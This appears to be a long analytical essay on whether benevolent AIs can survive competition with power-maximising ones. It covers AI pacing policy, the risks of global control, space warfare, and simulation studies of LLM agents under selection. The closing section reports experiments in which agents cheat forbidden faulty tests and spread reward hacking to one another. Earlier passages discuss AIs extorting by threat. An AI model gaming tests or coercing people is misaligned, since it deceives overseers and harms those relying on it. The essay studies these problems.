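The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Eli Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If the estimate is right, Anthropic may also have given up much less than six weeks of progress, so the delay is weak evidence about how much a company can hold back and still compete.

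Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company's plans to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that good behaviour can spread without compulsion. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is a version of the view that good behaviour helps a company compete. But he also wants a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside every frontier lab. The law would let the government block dangerous training, and would make each lab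 wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

If a wait applies to every lab, no lab loses its place, and the effect is larger than that of a wait that applies to only some. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

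Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had criticised Amodei's earlier proposals, arguing that independent monitors would achieve little without a government behind them. Bank regulators have an effect because they can impose serious penalties. The power to block training partly meets that objection.

An American law would not cover Chinese developers, and a country that taxes its own growth-seekers faces the same difficulty. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

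### The dangers of control

An authority strong enough to restrain every power-maximiser could also restrain everyone else. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton might turn out to be a permanent, oppressive global regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable because its rulers would never see a better way of life across the border and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

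The contest to become the authority that limits everyone else is also a danger. A power-maximising AI has more reason than a benevolent one to want that role, and fewer scruples about how to get it. Creating the authority could therefore repeat, in a single contest, the competition it was meant to prevent.

Stagnation could happen even under decent rulers. Robin Hanson has noted that organisms, companies, software and legal systems all seem to decay with age, and a world government would have no competitor to replace it when it decayed. If heavy regulation held both AIs in the growth model to 5% a year, the giver would keep its half, but after 50 years that half would be about 1,150 units, compared with 7,400 in a free contest where its share shrank. An AI that cares mainly about how many people it can help might therefore prefer the free contest.

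Rulers with good intentions could also make a mistake permanent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people in power may not come to agree on what is good, even with superintelligent advisers and plenty of time to think. Today's moral views may look similar only because nobody has thought very far, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still near each other after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

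The essay also points out that past victims of discrimination often won better treatment by campaigning for it. Chickens can't do that, and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't either. A benevolent AI that was wrong about which beings matter would do more lasting harm if nobody could overrule or outgrow it. Free competition can also make mistakes permanent if power-maximisers end up owning everything.

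Limits also bind only those who accept them. A world that held itself to 9% growth, and later met a neighbour that had grown at 10%, would be as badly placed as the steady giver. When an audience member asked about power-maximising aliens, Carlsmith conceded that a restrained civilisation would lose to them or get caught in a wasteful arms race. He guesses that life is so rare that there are none within reach. That guess doesn't address outsiders on Earth, such as a country that refuses to sign an agreement on limits.

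Carlsmith sees a choice between two frightening things, competition and control. The measures that might stop power-maximisers include a ban on creating them and enforced limits on reproduction, technology, military power or the settlement of space. He compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He isn't sure it is possible, since it would have to withstand internal conflict and surprises for a very long time. He also warns against comparing competition with an ideal version of control, because people who ask for more control may get a much worse version than they had in mind.

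He nevertheless concludes that the best futures would probably need considerable limits on competition, at least where power-maximisers are involved. He agreed with a questioner that it would help if people had to keep only one small range of values from becoming powerful and could leave everyone else free.

One reader of the talk thought even this was too pessimistic. The reader put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving power-maximisers without any limits would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The 80% is a guess, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If limits would otherwise work perfectly and a permanent tyranny would have no value, then on these numbers limits would be worth imposing only if their chance of causing such a tyranny were below about 20%.

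## Which costs of benevolence cannot be put off

A benevolent AI that postpones giving keeps its share of resources only if it can do whatever its rivals do until giving is safe. If benevolence requires it to act differently from them during the competition, it falls behind, however long it is willing to wait before donating.

### Two ways competition does harm

Suppose the two vending-machine AIs in the lobby start a price war and both sell sodas at a loss. Each would be better off if the war ended, whatever it plans to do with its profits, so each has a reason to agree to end it. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic, meaning that competition leaves every competitor worse off than some available alternative would. He is optimistic about avoiding many such cases, because nobody wants the bad outcome.

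Suppose one AI wins contracts by lying and the other refuses to lie. The liar is doing well and has no reason to stop. Christiano assumes that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use to gain influence. Carlsmith thinks this assumption fails here and treats the case as a separate and harder problem. He thinks "Meditations on Moloch" and much other writing on the subject conflate the two problems.

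The same act can raise either problem, depending on the rival. In a race to settle space, an AI might burn up a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. A benevolent AI and an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could agree not to do this, because each has another use for the galaxy. A power-maximiser has no such reason to agree, because it has no other use for the galaxy.

Whether an AI can put off acting on good values also depends on what people mean by "values". One reader of Carlsmith's talk suggested that the word covers both an agent's goals and the strategies by which it survives, and that this may explain why people disagree about Christiano's assumption. An agent can put off a goal, but if an AI's kindness is a way of behaving, it is much less clear that the AI could behave unkindly for a thousand years and then become kind again.

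### Urgent needs

A child with malaria needs treatment this week. If an AI invested one unit at the growth model's 10% return instead of spending it on her, it would have about 117 units in 50 years. An AI that counted only the number of people it helped might let her die to save more children later, but many people would hesitate to call it benevolent.

How much the AI loses by helping her depends on whether such needs grow as fast as its wealth. The steady giver donated a tenth of its earnings every year, and its share shrank towards nothing. Suppose it donates one unit in the first year, as before, but never raises the amount. After *t* years it has

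10 + 90 × 1.1^t

units, while its rival has 100 × 1.1^t. Its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. It could even raise its donation by 5% a year for ever, and its share would settle at about 44%. So an AI could go on buying mosquito nets indefinitely and lose only a slice of its share, as long as the number of children who need nets doesn't grow by 10% a year.

Christiano gives an example in which the slice is large. An AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the future. Humans control the other 99% but spend only a tenth of it on the future. The contest is then between 1 unit and 9.9 units, and the AI's share of the influence is

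1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2%

or about nine times its share of the resources. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, and thinks the majority might win some of it back by taxing savers.

The advantage is one-time if people save their tenth and let it compound. If they instead consume nine-tenths of their earnings each year, their capital grows at 1% while the AI's grows at 10%, and the AI owns half of everything after about 54 years.

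### Scruples and threats

Most scruples can't be put off until the competition ends, because they limit how an agent gets its resources, and it has to get them while it is still competing. An AI can delay a donation until year 50, for example, but being honest in year 50 doesn't undo a lie it told in year three.

Christiano concedes that strong scruples probably violate his assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. He doesn't expect the effect to be large, because he thinks what people want in the short term is mostly compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves. That seems reasonable for ordinary investment, where an honest AI can buy the same shares as a dishonest one, but less reasonable for bargaining, as one of his own examples shows.

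A minority with 1% of all resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority would give up 49 of its 99 units by agreeing. If it cares only about how many units it can expect to keep, it should agree once it thinks there is about a 50% chance that the minority would carry out the threat. If the minority asked for only ten units, about a 10% chance would be enough. The majority can't credibly make the same threat, because it has 99 units to lose and the minority has only one. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

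A benevolent AI could refuse to give in to threats without violating its principles. But some rivals may then carry out their threats, and Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that the future could lose much of its value this way, or even end up worse than nothing. Caring about others also gives rivals more to threaten, whereas they couldn't extort money from a power-maximiser by taking strangers hostage.

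### Fragile humans

An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would survive a plague that killed every human. It could therefore threaten to release one, and an AI that looks after people would have to take the threat seriously. Christiano thinks that in an extreme case people could go into cold storage until the danger passed, though most would hate the idea and he is almost certain it won't be necessary.

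People can also change their minds. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, a rival can redirect it by persuading Paul to want something else, without defeating the AI or killing Paul. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but he might not think such a life worth protecting.

Food and shelter for ten billion people would be a fixed expense, so they would take up a shrinking share of a growing AI's resources. Defending people against plagues and propaganda would be more like donating a tenth of earnings every year, because the defence has to keep up with attackers whose budgets grow with the economy. But machines are vulnerable too, as Christiano points out, because they depend on complicated infrastructure, which could turn out to be a bigger liability than humanity's dependence on ecosystems.

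Looking after people may also mean letting them make decisions, which can be slow. Christiano argued that if people expected their rivals' resources to prove more useful than their own, their AI would do better by copying the rivals. Wei Dai replied that it might have no way to do so. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may know that it is getting the better position and still be unable to stop it unless they let an AI of their own choose every move, in which case they would be supervising very little.

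A benevolent AI that asks humans for permission to expand may be refused. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* describes friendly AIs that answer to companies, police forces or governments. Settling space might fall outside those bodies' mandates, so the AIs would stay on Earth, while a hostile AI would not need anyone's permission to leave.

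### Reflection and caution

Christiano wanted humans to gather "flexible" influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Thinking about that puts an AI at little disadvantage if it can keep growing in the meantime, but at a greater one if it has to think before it acts. Carlsmith suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage even when they make mistakes by their own standards.

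In the growth model, if an AI stops for a year to think, its share drops from 50% to just under 48%. If both AIs were doubling every year, the same pause would cut its share to about 33%. Either way, the AI loses share only once and then grows as fast as its competitor.

The loss could be far greater if resources go to whoever arrives first. The philosopher Will MacAskill points out in *How to make the future better* that the solar system offers perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country or company that seized this energy could outgrow all the others without fighting anyone. He therefore sees a case for delaying large-scale space settlement, to keep options open. But if only the thoughtful delay, others will have claimed everything by the time they finish deliberating.

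Caution about disasters can also make an AI lose ground. Suppose a technology adds a percentage point to an AI's yearly growth but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing everybody, including the AIs. A reckless AI uses it and a cautious one doesn't. If they both survive for 50 years, the cautious AI's share will have fallen to 39%, as the steady giver's did, and it will have run the same 5% risk of being killed as the reckless AI.

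Christiano doubted that recklessness matters much, because it seems far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai replied that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and might build AIs to do it. Christiano agreed that anyone who wants an empty universe has an advantage.

### Strategies that cause suffering

The most profitable methods open to an AI may be cruel, just as keeping hens in cages makes eggs cheaper to produce. An AI can't use such methods now and be kind to the same victims later. Dai gave the example of software with parts that can suffer. He added that a rival might use such software on purpose, so that a kinder AI couldn't copy it, though Christiano wasn't sure that this was possible.

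Jim Buhler argues that a race to settle space would select against concern for suffering. He imagines two groups that want happiness. One has humane values and also wants to prevent suffering, while the other doesn't mind suffering. Suppose that settling space without precautions would cause *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value. Buhler calls *x*/10 the humane group's "disvalue penalty". The other group's penalty is always zero, so it can set off at once and at full speed.

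Buhler accepts that the humane group could put off designing happy minds until the race was over, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians put off building happy worlds. But it can't put off preventing suffering that happens during the race, in wars with neighbours or in the software that runs the expedition. The humane group would also spend time checking for errors that the other group wouldn't check for, because a small mistake in a program for creating pleasure might create agony. If humane people joined the other group to argue for caution, Buhler expects the ones who argued hardest to lose their influence or get thrown out.

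He is probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows its size, and he says he is deeply uncertain about it. The penalty measures how much the humane group would regret a reckless expansion, not how much speed it would lose by being careful. If painless software runs as fast as the painful kind, the group can insist on it and lose no speed, however large *x* is. On the other hand, Shulman's figures imply that over ten billion light years, losing even one part in a billion of its speed by being careful could be fatal to the group.

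### If the contest never ends

Suppose a patient AI plans to donate everything in year 50. When that year comes, it notices that it could give 10% more by waiting another year. The same is true in every year after that. Each delay looks like an improvement, but if the AI always delays, it never gives anything.

If the AI had more than about a 9% chance each year of losing everything, the extra 10% would no longer be worth waiting for. An AI in less danger could give a fixed or slowly growing sum from the start, as in the malaria example, and keep most of its share for ever. But after a hundred years, an AI that still gave one unit a year would be giving away less than a millionth of what it owned, and would not dare to give more even though it could do vastly more good.

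Giving on a larger scale has to wait until growth stops, which it will if resources run out. The giver can then spend its income as it likes, provided that nobody can take its capital. Suppose each AI has an income of 100 units a year, and the rival spends all of its income on weapons. If the giver can hold the rival off with 10 units a year, it has 90 left for good causes. If it has to match the rival's spending, it has nothing left, and the contest continues forever without any growth. If defence takes more spending than attack, the giver eventually loses its capital too.

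The expansion of the universe will eventually end some contests by putting rivals out of each other's reach. In a discussion of Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), one reader pointed out that in 100 to 150 billion years nothing outside the Local Group (our galaxy, Andromeda and some smaller neighbours) will be able to affect anything inside it. That would protect a benevolent AI here from rivals outside the Local Group, but not from those within it.

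### Attack against defence

Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that defenders would usually have the advantage, though he warns that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has gone through the argument step by step, imagining a war between two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Each belongs to a civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars and has nothing useful left to invent.

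The attacker could combine the power of its stars into a laser that would blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it can hit only things that move predictably, such as stars and planets. Millidge says attacking a civilisation scattered over billions of wandering habitats would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

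Missiles can steer, but one travelling at 90% of the speed of light would still give a defender who saw the launch more than 250,000 years to prepare, and the defender would only have to nudge it off course. Invasion ships must carry fuel to slow down when they arrive. If stopping one tonne of ship takes ten tonnes of fuel, the attacker has to launch eleven tonnes. The exhaust would also reveal the ships for thousands of years while they slowed down. Wiblin concludes that conquest would use more resources than it gained and that whoever settled a galaxy first would probably keep it.

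Stone, by contrast, thinks that at the limits of technology no defence will be good enough, so an evil superintelligence would be more powerful than a benevolent one, especially if it didn't care about its own survival. Countries take a very long time to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone's main example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space falls into a more stable state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. Stone puts the chance that this is possible at 50%. If it is, and each of 100,000 independent star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of setting it off, the chance of disaster reaches 50% in about 7,000 years.

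Part of this disagreement is about different kinds of attack. Stone is mostly worried about attacks that destroy things, while Millidge and Wiblin mostly discuss whether anyone could profit by taking them. Vacuum decay gives nobody any resources, so a power-maximiser would have no reason to cause it, though it might find the threat useful. The chance of conquest matters more to a giver deciding when it can stop arming and start giving. The case for defence looks better against conquest, though it concerns machines that nobody has built. One reader of Carlsmith's talk noted that the most efficient structures might be too big to dodge attacks, so a giver might have to accept a lower income to be safe. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert, is amazed at how confident people are that defence wins.

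The argument from distance doesn't apply near the Earth, where satellites are close together and follow predictable orbits. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that advances in weapons, mobility and tracking favour attackers there. Townsend, in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls this view a common misperception that drives states into arms races. A benevolent AI would have to survive while still near the Earth before distance could protect it.

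Castles and later trenches gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome each. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also by MacAskill, suggests that a defensive advantage could last once there is nothing left to invent. If star systems were then easy to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. The race to claim them might also start early, since MacAskill estimates that launching small craft to every star system in our galaxy, and to the galaxies beyond, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

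If defence took few resources, a benevolent AI could stop competing and start giving, but its earlier losses would be harder to recover. An AI that arrived late because it had been honest, careful or slow to decide could not get back what it had missed.

### Handicaps of bad values

Bad values can also put an AI at a competitive disadvantage, as a member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out. A sadistic AI that spent a tenth of its earnings on cruelty would fall behind as fast as a benevolent one that gave a tenth away. A tyrant may have to protect a fragile heir, and a fanatic may refuse to trade with unbelievers. A reckless AI that bets its whole business on one product may go bankrupt and leave its customers to a more careful competitor.

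Carlsmith concedes that his argument is "a little cheat-sy", because he gets to choose the rival. It would be surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over good ones, but the sets that do may never arise in practice. He also doubts that competitors can be put in a single ranking, since the winner can depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

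*We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026) gives a reason to think that the worst rivals won't be built. If intelligent agents drawn at random from all possible designs competed for scarce resources, ruthless ones would probably win. But developers will only ever try a tiny fraction of those designs, and the first superintelligence will most likely be a recognisable descendant of a model people already use, such as Claude.

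That is somewhat reassuring about how the competition starts, but less so about how it continues. When another questioner said that real AIs would be half-locusts at most, Carlsmith replied that even among fairly decent AIs, those that value growth for its own sake slightly more will tend to gain on the rest.

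## What simulated populations of AI agents show

Carlsmith's remark about half-locusts implies that if success decides which AIs multiply, the slightly greedier ones will spread. Since 2024, researchers have tested predictions like this on small populations of agents run by language models. The agents play games for points or food, and in most of the studies the successful ones then spread. These games are much simpler than an economy, but they put cooperative AI agents under selection on a small scale.

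### How the Moran process works

A Moran process keeps the population at a fixed size. All the agents play one another, and the process then copies one of them at random, with better odds for higher scorers. The copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. This repeats until only one type of agent is left.

Luck alone can bring that about. If every type scores equally well, a type's chance of taking over is its share of the starting population, so four agents out of twelve have a one-in-three chance. If one type always scores *r* times as much as the rest, its chance of taking over from *i* agents out of *N* is

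P = (1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−N))

A type that starts with four of the twelve agents wins 47% of the time if it scores 10% more than the others, and still wins 21% of the time if it scores 10% less. Researchers therefore learn very little from a single run and need hundreds.

### Four models under selection

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) ran this process with strategies from four language models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method came from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which tested the older ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

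Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language, then turned them into computer code that chose the moves during play. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the earlier example, but in points instead of euros. Every agent in the population had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy of that kind for each match.

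Zúñiga Bolívar asked for the strategies in three ways: plainly, with the game disguised as something like a trade negotiation, or with an instruction to criticise and rewrite the first answer. Four models and three ways of asking make twelve cases. Each case ran 500 times from a balanced population of twelve, with four agents per attitude, and 500 times from a population with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral. Zúñiga Bolívar then repeated everything with random errors that reversed a player's move one time in ten. These are the average results over the twelve cases:

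| Aggressive agents at the start | Errors | Aggressive wins expected from luck | Aggressive wins | Range across cases | Cooperative wins | Neutral wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 13% | 2–27% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 of 12 | 1 move in 10 | 33% | 29% | 14–40% | 37% | 34% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 42% | 12–65% | 31% | 28% |
| 8 of 12 | 1 move in 10 | 67% | 65% | 52–77% | 18% | 17% |

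Cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve balanced, error-free cases. Neutral strategies narrowly beat it in the other two, in one case by 4 runs out of 500. These two results barely count against cooperation, because the neutral strategies nearly always cooperate with anyone who isn't aggressive.

Without errors, aggressive agents did worse than chance would predict, even when they started as eight of the twelve agents, because they scored poorly against one another. With Zúñiga Bolívar's plain prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 point a round when they played each other, while its cooperative strategies earned 2.98. In a population with eight aggressors, a cooperative agent would average about 2.2 points a round and an aggressor about 1.3.

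Errors removed most of this advantage. With an aggressive majority, aggression won 52–77% of runs, against a baseline of 67%. It exceeded the baseline in three cases (77%, 73% and 70%), although the paper's text reports only two, and the 70% could easily be due to chance. Errors hurt cooperators more because cooperators have more to lose. Two aggressors who are already defecting lose nothing overall when one of them slips, but two reciprocators may start retaliating against each other, like the tit-for-tat players who take turns defecting. If each player slips one time in ten, at least one of them slips in 19% of rounds. That is a high rate for software, though an AI that misreads a partner's intentions could cause the same trouble without slipping.

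Revision also helped Claude's aggressive strategies, which earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones at the first attempt and 91% as much after Claude had revised both. When they started with eight of the twelve agents and there were no errors, they won 12% of runs before revision and 59% after it. But the revised strategies were no longer very aggressive. They earned 2.43 points a round from one another, much closer to the 3 points of full cooperation than to the 1 point of constant defection. They seem to resemble Carlsmith's half-locusts, because they became dangerous to the cooperative strategies when they began to cooperate most of the time.

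### What the cooperators gave

With plain instructions and no errors, the cooperative strategies in this study helped aggressors almost exactly as often as the aggressors helped them, so "cooperative" here doesn't mean generous in the sense that matters for a benevolent AI.

| Model | Rounds in which cooperative strategies helped aggressive ones | Rounds in which aggressive strategies helped cooperative ones |
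|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Three of the four models mostly withheld help from aggressors. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped them at a rate of 63%, but its aggressors returned nearly all of that help. The study therefore tests reciprocity rather than charity, and its results support the theory that conditional cooperators can withstand competition if they meet often and seldom make mistakes.

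Cooperators did give aggressors a little unreturned help by accident. In this game, dividing the difference between what two players earn from each other by five gives the difference in how often each helped. By that measure, when the game was disguised or the strategies had been revised, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperators helped aggressors in about 16 more rounds per hundred than the aggressors helped them. With errors, aggression won most often in these two cases, at 77% and 73%. This pattern is what theory predicts for players who help those who don't help back, but two cases from one model can't establish much, and disguise and revision changed other things as well.

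Reciprocity can also produce a surplus that an agent could give away. In the balanced Claude population, cooperative agents would average about 2.6 points a round and aggressive ones about 1.6. A cooperator could send a third of its earnings to the malaria charity and still keep more than the aggressors. But it would keep less than an equally cooperative neighbour that donated nothing, and Zúñiga Bolívar's populations contain no donors, so the simulations don't test how donors would fare against such neighbours.

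The choice of model made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most successful aggressors and GPT-5.4 Mini the least successful. Zúñiga Bolívar warns against attributing this to the companies' safety training, because each model also wrote its own code, and bad code can make a strategy lose regardless of its attitude.

### Advice from the survivors

Zúñiga Bolívar's agents handed down a fixed attitude, whereas those in the earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) handed down advice. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each and took turns as donor and recipient. A donor could give up any amount, and the recipient got twice as much. No two agents met more than once, so giving could benefit a donor only through its reputation. The donor saw how much the recipient had last given, how much the partner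 it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

After twelve rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies and joined the next game. This went on for ten generations.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more cooperative in three runs out of five. GPT-4o's became slightly less cooperative in all five, and several of Gemini 1.5 Flash's grew more cooperative for a while before cooperation fell sharply. The first generation's generosity seemed to matter a great deal. In Claude's three successful runs, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold of initial generosity below which cooperation fails to grow, but five runs are too few to locate one.

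In another version of the experiment, donors could punish recipients by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than they did without the option, while Gemini agents punished in 14% and ended up much poorer.

All these agents were instructed to finish with as many units as they could, and they knew that only the top half would survive. None of them was benevolent. In the successful runs, generous behaviour left agents better off even though they were only trying to get rich. This is encouraging for a benevolent AI whose partners can see its record, but the runs don't show whether gifts that nobody sees would also benefit the giver. Rankings of models also seem to go out of date quickly. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative here, but its successor was the most cooperative of the four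 that Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

### Groups of four and groups of 64

Both of those studies used two-player games, where an agent can refuse to help the particular partner that cheated. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that option in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 people, each with an AI assistant from one of three current models. The assistant followed a strategy its model had written under either a selfish instruction or a collective one, which used words such as "altruistic" and "benevolent". People compared results with a randomly chosen peer and tended to copy the model and instruction of whoever had done better. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, with a small chance each time that somebody would switch at random.

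The assistants played three games. In the public goods game, the group doubles every contribution and divides the total equally among its members. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest from a shared resource that grows back only if they leave enough of it. The table shows the share of people still using the collective instruction at the end and the group's welfare on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

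| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Random switching alone would keep about half of the people on the collective instruction. Compared with that baseline, selection did little harm to the instruction in two of the three games when groups had four members, but it severely reduced its use in all three when groups had 64.

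The payoffs in the public goods game explain part of the difference. Someone who contributes one unit in a group of four gets half a unit back and loses the other half. In a group of 64, the contributor gets back a thirty-second of a unit and loses the rest. Players also saw only how many others had contributed in the last round, and they could not punish a free-rider without hurting everyone else. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and that these groups do so well that other people copy them.

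The benevolent instructions came closest to producing unconditional giving in the collective risk game. Across every possible history of a short four-player game, the collective strategies contributed 70–91% of the time, depending on the model. They also fared worst in this game, in both group sizes. Some of their contributions were wasted, because once half the group has contributed, any further contributor gives up a point and helps nobody.

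Zúñiga Bolívar describes Willis and colleagues as finding that newer models make outcomes for society worse, and asks how to reconcile this with the cooperative results from the Moran process. The main results in the version presented in May 2026 compare three current models with one another, so they can't show a trend over time. All three did badly in large groups. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, since reciprocity works well between two players who can retaliate but badly in an anonymous crowd.

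Competition between groups can also change how agents behave without any copying. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) put six agents into two teams. With two of the three small models they tested, cooperation was highest when agents met repeatedly and their teams also competed. One model, Phi-4, cooperated 21% of the time with repeated meetings alone, 13% with team rivalry alone and 43% with both. Most of the added cooperation was between teammates, so an outsider such as a malaria patient would gain little from it.

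### Hunters and their children

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a richer world in which language-model agents live as prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They can hunt, gather, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. Each run starts with two agents of each of four moral types, and children always inherit their parent's type. Universal agents care about everybody, reciprocal agents about those who care back, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents only about themselves. A type counts as surviving if at least one member is alive after 80 steps.

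| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Selfish agents did worst overall, partly because of how Zhou and colleagues define them. They abandon their children, who are born with only 3 of a possible 40 health points. A power-maximising AI would look after its copies, so the kin-focused agents are a better stand-in for it. They invest in their own line and may rob or kill anyone outside it. Under ordinary conditions, they survived more often than any other type because they accepted the universal agents' help and used what they saved to support their own children.

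The universal agents are the closest to a benevolent AI in any of these studies. They care even about those who have hurt them, and they always refuse to rob or fight. They survived in 12 of 20 runs, including all four in which agents could not see one another's moral type. Zhou and colleagues think this is because judging others takes time and leads to mistakes. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a friend for an enemy and shut it out. Universal agents could help without judging anyone first, and other agents had no reason to fear them.

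These results are encouraging for kindness, but each setting was run only four times. Universal agents may also stop working with anyone who exploits them, so their help is conditional. And a good chance of killing an animal takes about four hunters, so it is especially valuable in this world to be someone others want to work with, and those a universal agent feeds can later hunt with it.

### Starving beside a full lake

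Agents can also starve because they show restraint. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents a lake to fish in without telling them how their choices would affect their catch or the fish stock. Each agent decided how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount every round and starved if its savings ran out. Agents could see how others were doing, pay to punish someone and vote on a rule for the group. Some began with altruistic beliefs, such as wanting to preserve the lake for future generations, and others with selfish ones.

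Societies of the larger models lasted longer when they began altruistic in a simulated lake where fish bred slowly. When fish bred quickly, the smaller models tended to last longer if they began selfish, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. In Gupta and colleagues' equation, the slow lake can replace at most 5% of its full stock each round and the fast one 15%, so restraint that preserves the fish in the slow lake may be unnecessary in the fast one.

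The choice of model mattered much more than the starting beliefs. In the fast lake, it accounted for 28% of the variation in how long societies lasted, while the mix of altruists and selfish agents accounted for 2%. Gupta and colleagues did not replace or copy any agents, and they counted a society as collapsed as soon as one member starved. The study therefore measures whether a group lasts, not whether altruists outlast selfish neighbours. It does identify a mistake that a benevolent AI could make anywhere: giving away what it needs to keep operating. A vending-machine AI that gave away the money for its computing power, for example, would go out of business even without competition from rivals.

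### Cheating that spreads by example

A population of AI agents can become less scrupulous because selection replaces its scrupulous members or because those members lose their scruples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass it only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

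When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a shared record of their teammates' work that contained only honest code, 4% cheated. When the record showed a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) went on to cheat.

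Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. But if the system had already accepted a cheat before the warnings, 82% of agents cheated anyway.

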